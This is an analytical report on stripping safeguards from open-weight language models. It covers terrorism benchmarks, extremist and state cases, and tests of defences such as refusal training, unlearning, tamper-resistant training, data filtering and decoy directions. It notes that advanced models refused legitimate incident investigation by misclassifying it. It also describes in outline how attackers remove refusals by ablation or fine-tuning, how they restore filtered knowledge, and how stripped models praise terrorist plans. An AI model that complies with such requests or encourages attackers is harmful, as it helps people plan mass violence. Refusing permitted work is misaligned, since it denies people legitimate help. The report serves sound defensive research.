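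About a third of all responses met that standard. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Heretic's keyword count could easily include that 15% as refusals. The models' safety training was also uneven, as they refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting a gun.

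A larger second edition followed in October 2026, with 627 requests for each model. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* explains that these were about 200 questions asked in three ways: by a declared terrorist, as part of a covert operation, and by a "safety researcher". According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, each model received a score out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with serious subjects weighted more heavily. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

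By that standard, 81 of the 134 ranked models failed, as did all 13 stripped models in the test. A good score for the original evidently doesn't carry over to stripped copies. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after someone had removed its refusals. Falcon3-7B, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 99 and refused to help a declared terrorist make a fake charity look legitimate, but a stripped version listed 12 tactics.

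The failure rate for ordinary models sounds worse than it is, because one bad answer in 627 is enough to fail. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that declared terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, while supposed safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time. In the pilot three months earlier, the figures were 17% for an openly harmful purpose and 42% for research. The drop may not mean that models improved greatly, because the group also changed the models, the questions and probably the way it counted.

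These tests show that removing refusals works on requests about terrorism much as it does on other harmful requests. They are weaker evidence that the modified models are dangerous. According to CBS News, the group concedes that it tested only whether models supply the requested content, not whether anyone could use it. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and removing its refusals did not make it better at chemistry.

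Bad advice can still do harm if it comes with encouragement. When a self-declared terrorist asked the stripped Llama about setting up a fake charity, its answer began "A clever and concerning plan!" WXXI News reports that Samuel Hunter of NCITE, the American counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that such encouragement worries him more than the instructions do. He imagines someone with no other social contact whose chatbot praises the idea of building a bomb. A small model could give that praise as well as a large one. The concern is plausible, but neither Hunter's remark nor the benchmark shows how often such encouragement changes what a person does.

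Hunter and his colleagues have shown stripped models to American lawmakers. NCITE (2026) describes a workshop in April at which Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE took the models back to Congress in September. In these demonstrations, somebody had already found a model, installed it and put a laptop in front of the user, so the lawmakers didn't see whether a person without help would have got that far.

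Hugging Face, which hosts many of the stripped models, disputes how Tech Against Terrorism interprets its results. Yacine Jernite, who leads its work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the work as an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. The incident shows that refusals can block legitimate work, but it is less clearly a defence of stripped models, since Jernite doesn't say that anyone had altered the ones his company used.

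### What extremists have done

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* describes three of them that a British public inquiry heard about: a car bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, a stabbing by a 16-year-old in Finland that May, and a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi that November. In each, the attacker or an accomplice reportedly used ChatGPT.

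The plotters in the Delhi case were well educated. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Indian prosecutors describe a cell of radicalised medical professionals and say that one member asked a commercial language model about bomb engineering. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) adds that the group had an "in-house engineer" who used ChatGPT and YouTube. They could probably have learned to run a stripped model, but neither account suggests that they tried.

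A Sydney boy who began planning an attack in 2024, just after turning 14, is at the other end of the range. Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* reports that he asked ChatGPT about security at the Opera House and whether prisoners could follow the news. He looked for bomb instructions on Telegram. An ordinary chatbot might answer many questions like those he asked ChatGPT, because tourists and students ask them too.

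Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, is the best test of whether an organisation with people and money goes further. Antonia Jülich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* recounts that both of the movement's factions set up AI units, and that trainers from the Islamic State taught commanders how to get around safety filters. The factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, build explosives and avoid detection. One faction also used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film, and 18 fighters died in training.

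Boko Haram's AI units count as end users on the working scale, despite their staff and training, because The Decoder reports nothing about altered weights. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but using its chatbot doesn't change them. Former members can't describe what the group has done since they left, so the units may have started altering weights since then.

Two reports come closer to tampering. One concerns a self-described National Socialist who sold an extremist chatbot for $14.88, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that he removed the model's guardrails himself. Enter.co, relaying a *WIRED* article, writes that he trained his chatbot on a model that was already modified. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, says only that the seller took a model and "gave it a persona", which might have meant writing a prompt. The seller could therefore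 be a producer, someone who fine-tuned another producer's work, or a builder who never changed the weights.

CBS News reports that, apart from this one chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models. Tech Against Terrorism presumably means the stripped models, since its list has more than 30 cases involving AI of some kind. The research doesn't support LBC's headline, which states that extremists strip AI chatbots "to help plan terror attacks".

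In the other report, WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, noticed the message, but nobody seems to have confirmed the claim. Even if it is true, the person may have used a website that sells access to such a model.

### Why so few extremists seem to bother

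Unmodified models already produce a good deal of dangerous content. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) describes an Anti-Defamation League test of 17 open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. A prompt about untraceable home-made guns and silencers produced dangerous content 68% of the time. Closed models can produce such content too. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) describes tests by the security company Alice in which researchers used only conversation. One model refused to explain how to rig an explosive, then complied when the researcher repeated the request with the word "theoretically" added.

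Klempner also argues that the effort of switching to an open model deters some would-be attackers. He relies on a rule that each doubling of the effort a plot requires makes about half of them give up, so if the effort is multiplied by k, about 1/k of them carry on. He thinks moving to an open model and learning to remove its safeguards is enough by itself to double the effort, so about half would drop out.

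That seems far too high for someone who downloads a model that is already stripped. Suppose a plot takes 200 hours, and finding and installing such a model takes five. The effort rises by 2.5%, and by Klempner's rule about 98% of the attackers carry on. He doesn't measure the effort involved, and his employer's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can do this. Klempner's argument works better for someone whose installation fails and who has nobody to ask. His stronger reason is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, especially on the hardest technical problems.

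Habit probably matters more than either. Brian Fishman of OpenAI told the British inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT wasn't surprising, because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise the assumption that extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully. According to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*, Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, said in 2025 that without more evidence of its use, the threat from generative AI was "purely theoretical". Cases since then have made his remark outdated for ordinary chatbots, but it is still close to the truth for stripped models.

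This could change without anyone becoming more skilled. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 about credible and imminent attack plans. Extremists who learn of this have a reason to prefer a less capable model that nobody monitors. Such models are already available. Tech Against Terrorism found that a version with the safeguards removed now appears less than three days after a new open-weight model's release on average, compared with more than 24 days in 2024. It also found over 29,000 repositories advertised as uncensored on Hugging Face in late September 2026.

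### A Chinese military model built on Llama

The clearest state case is ChatBIT, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters that six Chinese researchers fine-tuned to answer military questions. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, examined the researchers' paper for the news agency Reuters. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They intended ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

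It is hard to tell how capable ChatBIT was. The researchers claimed that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this. Their training data contained only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Meta had an interest in playing the story down, but her point agrees with other evidence that brief fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. The researchers also didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

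ChatBIT may not count as tampering. The researchers wanted a model that was better at military conversation, and Pomfret and Pang report nothing about refusals. The starting model may not have been trained to refuse. Pomfret and Pang identify it as Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, a base model without safety training. Meta released Llama 2 that July, in both base and chat versions.

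The only barrier the researchers clearly ignored was Meta's licence, which prohibited military use. Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised but had few means of enforcing the ban. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, says of ChatBIT that once Meta has released a model, others can adapt it for purposes the licence forbids.

Other cases are less clear, or involve no change to the weights:

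| Case | Model | Did the users change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Llama, 13 billion parameters | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| Electronic-warfare research at AVIC, a Chinese state aircraft maker | Llama 2 | Unclear |
| "Intelligence policing" in China | Llama | Unclear |
| Malware that Russian state hackers used | An open model hosted online | No sign of it |

Pomfret and Pang mention the two middle cases only briefly. At AVIC, two researchers described using Llama 2 for "the training of airborne electronic warfare interference strategies", which could mean they trained Llama or used it to train something else. The policing paper described processing large amounts of data to help officers make decisions, which a police force could do with Llama exactly as Meta released it.

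Google reported that the malware in the Russian case sent its requests to Hugging Face while it ran, so the hackers didn't have to put a large model on the victim's computer. They also had no obvious need to tamper with a model, since malware can request a few lines of code without revealing what the code is for, as HONESTCUE did with Gemini. State hackers have also used Gemini.

### Why a state may not need to tamper

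Much of what a government wants from a language model is routine work, such as translating intercepted messages, summarising reports and sorting police records. These tasks rarely prompt a refusal, so an unmodified model will do. If the model lacks specialist vocabulary, engineers can fine-tune it, but companies adapt models in the same way.

A government that wants help with something a public model refuses can go to a developer. Every safety-trained model exists in some form before its refusal training, and the company that made it can supply that version or train a new one. Several Chinese companies could do this, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. When the ChatBIT team started work, a foreign model may have been the best it could download. A Chinese military laboratory starting now would have strong domestic models to choose from and could ask their makers for help. It would also have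 plenty of people to draw on, as researchers at Georgetown University counted 370 Chinese institutions that had published work related to general AI by 2023.

The most capable states also gain less from any one model. A state with hundreds of experienced hackers doesn't depend on a Llama model with its refusals removed. De Gregorio expects such states to use AI mainly to support the hackers they already employ and to work faster, since they could carry out serious attacks before these models existed. He adds that they might develop new kinds of attack, which is harder to rule out.

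### The case of a poorer state

All of this assumes a state with an AI industry or the money to build one. A government under sanctions might have a weapons programme and some competent engineers but no company that could train a leading model. It could use a foreign closed model, but the developer might see its requests, and the supplier's government might cut it off. Klempner describes such a cutoff in June 2026, when the US government demanded that Anthropic stop providing its Fable 5 model to foreign nationals, and the company took the model offline.

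An open-weight release solves most of these problems. The *International AI Safety Report*, which WXXI News cites, puts open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. This government would get a model that someone else had trained at great expense, and no foreign official could take it back. It would still need staff and enough processors to run a large model, and sanctions may make the processors hard to buy. Almost any state could afford the roughly seven-figure training budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined.

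Such a government might also have good reason to tamper, though perhaps not for hacking, since SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks it received. If a model refused to help with chemical or biological weapons, the government's engineers could remove the refusals with free software. Unlike Colin, the clerk with the free program, the government also has unpublished research it could use to try to restore any relevant knowledge the developer had filtered out, and weapons scientists who could judge whether the answers were right.

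This argument rests on costs and incentives, and no documented case supports it. A weapons programme also needs materials, equipment and practical experience that no language model supplies, so the gain from a model could be real but small. Still, the argument is a reason not to assume that all states have China's options.

### What silence is worth

If investigators find no trace of tampering, the importance of that depends on how likely they were to find it. Let p be the probability, before looking, that a group uses a tampered model, and d the chance that this would have become public if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability falls to

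p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

For illustration, let both kinds of actor have p = 0.5. Police often seize an attacker's devices, prosecutors describe them in court and members of armed groups defect, so d might be 0.6 for an extremist group. The lack of reports then lowers the probability from 50% to about 29%. For a state programme that runs a model on its own isolated machines, d might be 0.05, and the probability falls only to about 49%.

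The true values are unknown, and for extremists d may be lower than 0.6. Use of an ordinary chatbot is much easier to trace than use of a private model, because the company has the user's account details and often a record of the conversation. Investigators may not recognise a stripped model on a seized laptop, or a prosecutor may not think it worth mentioning. Courts are also slow. The Sydney boy was sentenced more than two years after his arrest, and anyone who started using Heretic in early 2026 may not have come to trial yet. The lack of cases so far is therefore decent evidence about 2024 and 2025 but much weaker evidence about the present.

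Even the positive evidence about states is skewed towards work that isn't secret. ChatBIT became known because its makers published a paper, which people working on a secret and successful system would be unlikely to do. De Gregorio points out that an attack is hard to trace to a particular open-weight model, since users can disable any watermark (a hidden mark in the output) and keep no record of what they ran. Published papers can show that military researchers are interested in open models and able to fine-tune them, but not whether a weapons laboratory has secretly done the same.

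## Which attackers do today's safeguards stop?

Most existing safeguards fail against attackers much weaker than a government, so a government would rarely need its full resources to remove them from a model. Filtering the training data is the main exception.

Researchers test safeguards by carrying out the attacks themselves, rather than by recruiting hobbyists or criminal gangs. They report how much text, training and computing time they used. Placing a result on the working scale requires judging who else could have done the same.

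### Refusal training

In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues built a shared set of tests for comparing models and defences under the same attacks. They attacked 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, mostly by fine-tuning. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They graded each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

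Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no safer, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

A skilled individual could run all of these attacks. A tool user doesn't need them, because Heretic removes refusals automatically. Newer models are not consistently harder for it to modify. Refusal training therefore stops only end users who run the original model.

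### Moving safety into pretraining

Some researchers have tried to build in safety throughout training instead of adding it at the end. In safety pretraining, the developer drops unsafe documents, rewrites others as educational or cautionary text, tags harmful passages and adds conversations in which an assistant refuses. A model that relies on several signals to recognise a harmful request should lose less of its safety when somebody removes one.

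Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this on six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each with a different mixture of these ingredients. They removed one direction from the activations while each model ran, then gave it 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The version with every ingredient still refused most of the harmful requests and changed least. The version with rewritten text but no tags or refusal conversations refused the largest number of harmful requests before the removal, but lost many of those refusals afterward.

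Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. But none of the six versions they list was trained that way, and the one that combined refusals with rewritten text held up fairly well.

Their attack was also mild, because they used the same settings for every model and didn't search for better ones. The edit removed none of Qwen3's refusals, but Young's automated searches removed most refusals from later Qwen models. So the full recipe withstood roughly what a person could do by running an early script once. Colin's program would try dozens of edits, and nobody has reported running it on these models.

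Fine-tuning seems to be a greater problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from the same safety-pretraining project didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. A skilled individual could probably undo this defence.

### Unlearning

Che and colleagues found that tampering can restore much of what most unlearning methods suppress. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, trains small adapters on hazardous and harmless text. The adapters push the model's activations on hazardous text at right angles to their old values, so that later layers can't use them, and keep its activations on harmless text as they were.

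O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to a model with 6.9 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology. The model's performance on hazardous biology quickly recovered.

An attacker therefore may not need hazardous text or knowledge of the subject. A skilled individual can do this, and a company that fine-tunes the model for customer service might do it by accident. A tool user with a coding agent could probably do it too, though nobody has tested that.

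### Rehearsing the attack

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for fine-tuning by simulating it. In TAR, the best-known method, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model and adjusts the original so that the attack achieves less. In outline, the developer looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

R(θ) + λH(A(θ))

A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and H measures how harmful the attacked model is. R measures how badly the original model does on ordinary tasks. The number λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance. The method takes a lot of compute because each round of training includes a small attack. It prepares the model only for the kinds of attack that the developer simulates.

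Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B released by TAR's creators. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. An attacker would have little reason to choose such a model when better ones are available.

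The team also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models with 8 billion parameters. None withstood the full range of attacks. Some did better once the researchers tuned them and limited the attack to 64 steps on data with only 2% harmful examples. Under these conditions, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. That could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and can limit what customers upload, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore both limits.

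A tool user may be able to avoid fine-tuning altogether. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and a similar defence, SEAM, kept the success rate of harmful requests below 10% when nobody attacked them. Refusal ablation and prefilling, neither of which involves training, raised that rate to between 16% and 97%. Prefilling doesn't count as tampering, because the user only writes the start of the answer and the model continues it.

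Developers can also simulate ablation during training. The same study proposes a defence that does this, which lowered the attack's success rate in every setting but did not fully stop the attack. Hossain and colleagues included an earlier defence of this kind among their 21 models, and it also failed against at least one other attack.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering has survived much stronger attacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood a 300-million-token attack, which the researchers ran twice by adjusting every weight and twice with LoRA. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $170 at the rate of $5 per processor-hour used in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). A skilled individual could afford to run it many times.

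The text is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents from WMDP, a project that collects harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. WMDP's datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to create. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, which would put the attack beyond most skilled individuals but within reach of an organised group. This estimate is rough, since the $200,000 also paid for the test questions, and a microbiologist might already have suitable papers.

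Pasting the missing information into the request takes much less effort than fine-tuning the model. To test this attack, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with another model's help and supplied a research abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well on the questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together.

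An end user can paste in a paper without changing any weights, but it is unclear how much this helps, because someone who can find the right paper could also read it. The test questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, so they tested reading, not the ability to combine many papers or work out why an experiment failed. Human experts search for technical information better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful than an unfiltered one, but they know of no direct test on large models.

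Later studies have found both stronger and weaker protection:

| Study | Largest model | What the developer withheld | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | 1.8 billion parameters | Medical text | Undoing the filter took 1.5 to 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning |
| *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Fine-tuning on the withheld data restored almost all of the lost ability |
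| *DETER* | 1 billion | Medical text | Active suppression raised the text needed more than twentyfold over filtering alone |

The range in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) comes from different ways of filtering. Removing individual tokens gave the strongest protection. Dropping whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, was only 1.5 times as hard to undo as a leading unlearning method, a much smaller advantage than they had found. Some of the gap may come from how recovery was measured, which was by how well the model predicted medical text in the 2026 paper and by its answers to biology questions in O'Brien and colleagues' work.

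The protein study involved models that process biological sequences rather than ordinary language. Larger models needed more computing to restore the lost ability, which is encouraging for defenders. But the researchers already had the withheld data, so the study gives little reassurance about attackers who can get it too.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on the filtered text and also periodically trained it in reverse on the unwanted subject, making text about that subject less probable. Nobody has shown that the twentyfold increase would hold for biology in a larger model, but if it did, 300 million tokens would become six billion, which might be too much for many organised groups.

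Filtering may also work much better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether a developer can filter out offensive hacking without damaging defensive security work, because both rely on much the same knowledge. All of these models are also small. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained.

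### Why a test can flatter a safeguard

A safeguard may pass a test only because the attack was weak. Researchers often test with one method and one learning rate, while a real attacker can keep changing both. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives an example using the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Parts of a language model multiply two sets of numbers together, so doubling one set and halving the other leaves every output unchanged. A similar change can still affect how quickly fine-tuning works.

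After such a change, the unfiltered model responded to the attack more slowly than the strongly filtered one, even though it had lost no knowledge. This shows that the speed of one fixed attack is an unreliable measure of how much knowledge a model lacks. The result applies to particular runs with a limited budget, and it doesn't show that filtering is useless.

People who build a defence tend to test it themselves, and they have less reason than an attacker to keep trying after an attack fails. Casper and colleagues report that developers' own studies often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers have found resistance to only several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because each step uses many examples. At 16 per step, as in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Even so, the outside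 tests broke defences that their creators had considered durable.

Testing one attack at a time can also miss a defence's weaknesses. The defences against fine-tuning failed against ablation, and filtering with circuit breaking failed against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have not yet tried merging, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or compression as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant methods.

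Some faults in testing make safeguards look weaker than they are. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice biology test, where random guessing gives 25%. A tampered model could therefore appear to recover knowledge when it has only learned a shortcut, so the researchers removed the easily guessed questions. An attack can also make a model compliant but incompetent. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much an attack could damage the model, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its general knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

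Most developers had published no tampering tests when Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten model families in October 2025. The ten were among the most downloaded families released that year, and each came from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some may have done such work without reporting it. Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the nine without reported tests, has since called testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release, in a framework written with Concordia AI (Tse and colleagues).

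The table below shows who could undo each safeguard without help, judging by what the attacks required. "Implied" means the result follows from a weaker attacker's success. The table omits end users because they depend on what others publish.

| Safeguard | Tool user | Skilled individual | Organised group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fails | Fails | Fails (implied) | Fails (implied) |
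| Safety pretraining | Held against one mild edit; untested against an automated search | Probably fails against fine-tuning | Untested; probably fails (implied) | Untested; probably fails (implied) |
| Unlearning | Untested; probably fails if an agent does the fine-tuning | Fails | Fails (implied) | Fails (implied) |
| Tamper-resistant training | Often fails against refusal ablation | Fails | Fails (implied) | Fails (implied) |
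| Data filtering, for knowledge such as biology | Untested; should hold, since refusal-removal tools add no knowledge | Held up to about 300 million tokens in its creators' tests; fails if the attacker also supplies the text in the request | Untested with a larger or better collection of text | Untested; enough data would undo it |
| Filtering with active suppression | Untested | Raised the cost for a small model and medical text; untested on hazardous subjects | Untested | Untested |

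## Which attackers should safeguards be designed to stop?

Almost any safeguard stops an end user who uses only the original model, but no known safeguard would stop a state programme with suitable data. Developers have to choose how capable an attacker to defend against between these extremes, because stronger defences cost more and can damage the model, as tamper-resistant training did to Llama 3.

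Tse and colleagues give the main reason to be cautious about designing safeguards only for the largest group of attackers: one release exposes a model to every type of actor at once. They think the interaction between types matters more than any one type, because once one team has removed a model's safeguards, everyone else can use its copy. A safeguard that defeats 99% of the people who attack it might therefore protect nobody for long if one of the remaining 1% publishes their modified model.

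### Stopping the unskilled majority

The least ambitious goal is to stop someone like Colin, who can remove a model's refusals only with a program that does it for him. People in his position probably far outnumber those who can edit a model unaided, and a defence that makes the program fail stops all of them until somebody updates the program.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, designed a defence for roughly this purpose. Refusal ablation compares a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find the refusal direction, then removes it. Their defence rewires a few neurons that normally contribute little, so that a harmful request also sets off a large signal in an unrelated direction. An attacker who makes the usual comparison finds and removes mostly this decoy, which leaves most of the real refusal mechanism in place. For a given choice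 of settings, the defence takes about two minutes to compute on one data-centre processor.

The defence worked well against ready-made software. After Heretic edited an ordinary Llama 3 8B, the model complied with 88.7% of harmful prompts. On the defended version, the best of 200 trial edits reached only 18%. A more persistent attacker, who repeatedly searched for a direction and removed it, raised compliance to 65%. The best of the rival defences, which all require retraining the model, limited the same attacker to 58%.

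Muhamed and colleagues say their decoy defence is meant to stop an attacker who has limited resources, knows about the defence and can change the weights, but doesn't fine-tune the model and can't get a copy from before the decoy was added. This leaves out attackers who fine-tune, which a skilled individual can do. It also means that a developer has to add the decoy before release, since it can't protect a model that people have already downloaded.

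The best argument for aiming this low is that many people who might misuse a model won't work hard at it. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that filters run alongside a model still deter unsophisticated actors and prevent some accidental misuse, even though anyone can switch them off. A defence that takes two minutes to compute can be worthwhile even if it achieves little.

But Colin doesn't have to defeat the decoy himself. He only needs somebody else to defeat it and upload the result.

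### How likely is it that somebody publishes?

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of them independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a new safeguard and publishing the result. The chance that they all fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,055 times, or about 35%. The chance of at least one public copy is therefore

1 − 0.999^1055 ≈ 65%.

If each producer's chance of breaking the safeguard is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a public failure falls to about 10%. To get it below 5%, the developer would need a safeguard that each producer had only about a 1 in 21,000 chance of breaking. On these assumptions, a safeguard that stops 99.9% of producers is still more likely than not to fail in public.

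None of these chances comes from data, and the number of producers is only a rough guide to how many people would try. It covers everyone who stripped any model over about 26 months, mostly by easy methods, and many of them would give up if stripping a model were hard. But it leaves out people who might join in because the safeguard was a challenge, and academics who publish attacks to show that a defence is weak.

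The assumption that producers act independently and have equal chances matters more. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Illustrative assumption | Chance of at least one public copy |
|---|---|
| Each producer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance | 65% |
| Each producer has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance | 10% |
| The chance is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, and each producer makes ten independent attempts | 65% |
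| Twenty-two producers have a 1 in 20 chance each, and the others have none | 68% |
| All producers depend on one tool, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working | 0.1% |

Repeated attempts help attackers only if the attempts differ, because running the same program again with the same settings will usually fail for the same reason. But published weights don't change, so attackers can keep trying for years as new methods appear. Even a low chance of success per attempt can therefore add up to a high overall chance.

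Unequal skill is the assumption that most weakens the case for stopping only the majority of attackers. In the fourth row, the average chance is still about 1 in 1,000, but only 22 people have any chance at all. (That is the number of accounts that made 31% of the original stripped models, although a prolific producer isn't necessarily a skilled one.) A defence that stops only the other 1,033 producers therefore leaves the 68% figure unchanged.

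Shared methods are harder to assess. If everyone relies on the same tool and it fails, a public copy becomes much less likely, but if it works, hundreds of copies might appear within days. The tool's author can also change a method that fails, as Weidmann did with Heretic. The chance of a first public copy may therefore depend mainly on the few people who invent methods, while the other thousand or so producers mostly determine how many copies follow.

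### When a broken safeguard doesn't lead to a public copy

The calculation assumes that anyone who breaks a safeguard also publishes the result. But an attacker may not publish, or may publish something few people can get or run.

Criminal groups and state programmes have good reasons to keep a modified model private. If they do, the safeguard still works against everyone else until another attacker breaks it.

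Hubs may also refuse to host the model. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that don't refuse harmful requests, but it might well reject one that somebody had retrained on weapons research, just as the largest image hub rejects models made for child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues note that hubs can struggle to identify models that break their rules, and a producer could post the file elsewhere. Even so, far fewer people would come across it.

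Model size is another obstacle. Few people can run the largest models at home, so a copy with its safeguards removed may have little effect until a company such as Abliteration.ai offers access to it. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories it catalogued involved models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on ordinary graphics cards and laptops.

The fourth obstacle applies only to some safeguards. Hobbyists remove refusals because refusals annoy them, or because they object to a company deciding what a model may discuss. If a developer has filtered the literature on making viruses more contagious out of the training data, a novelist or a security tester probably won't miss it. Most hobbyists have no reason to spend months collecting papers in an unfamiliar subject to put it back, with some risk of attracting the police.

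### Refusals and missing knowledge call for different targets

A developer who wants refusals to last needs safeguards that can stop the most skilled hobbyist willing to share a copy with the refusals removed. Removing refusals takes no dangerous data, many people want the result for harmless reasons, and at least some of those people like to publish. A defence that stops only average hobbyists may work for a while, but end users will be able to get a stripped model once a more skilled hobbyist shares one.

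Nobody has shown how to meet this target. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a possible reason. They distinguish knowledge, such as the details of a laboratory method, from what they call propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request. A model learns precise knowledge from a small subset of its training documents, so a developer can leave those documents out. A willingness to comply doesn't require particular facts, so there may be nothing specific to remove. They present this as speculation, but it fits their finding that filtering out toxic and harmful text didn't consistently make models resist fine-tuning.

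When a model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants, the relevant attacker may be a group with skill in both machine learning and the subject. Computing power is a minor obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. The attacker also needs good text to train on and the knowledge to recognize it. O'Brien and colleagues used fairly harmless documents as stand-ins in their attack, and they expect genuinely hazardous material to take more expertise to assemble.

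This gives a reasonable case for designing safeguards against moderately skilled groups that want to cause mass harm. A lone novice would struggle to restore the knowledge or to use it in a laboratory. A state has its own scientists and other ways of getting a model. A group with a few trained people and some money, such as a successor to Aum Shinrikyo, might fall in between, and a missing piece of knowledge could decide whether its attack works. Anthropic's phrase "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" describes the same sort of attacker.

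One good objection to this approach is that no documented group has tried to restore hazardous knowledge to a model, so developers would have to imagine the attacker they are designing for. Defenders of the approach can answer that a single success might kill thousands of people.

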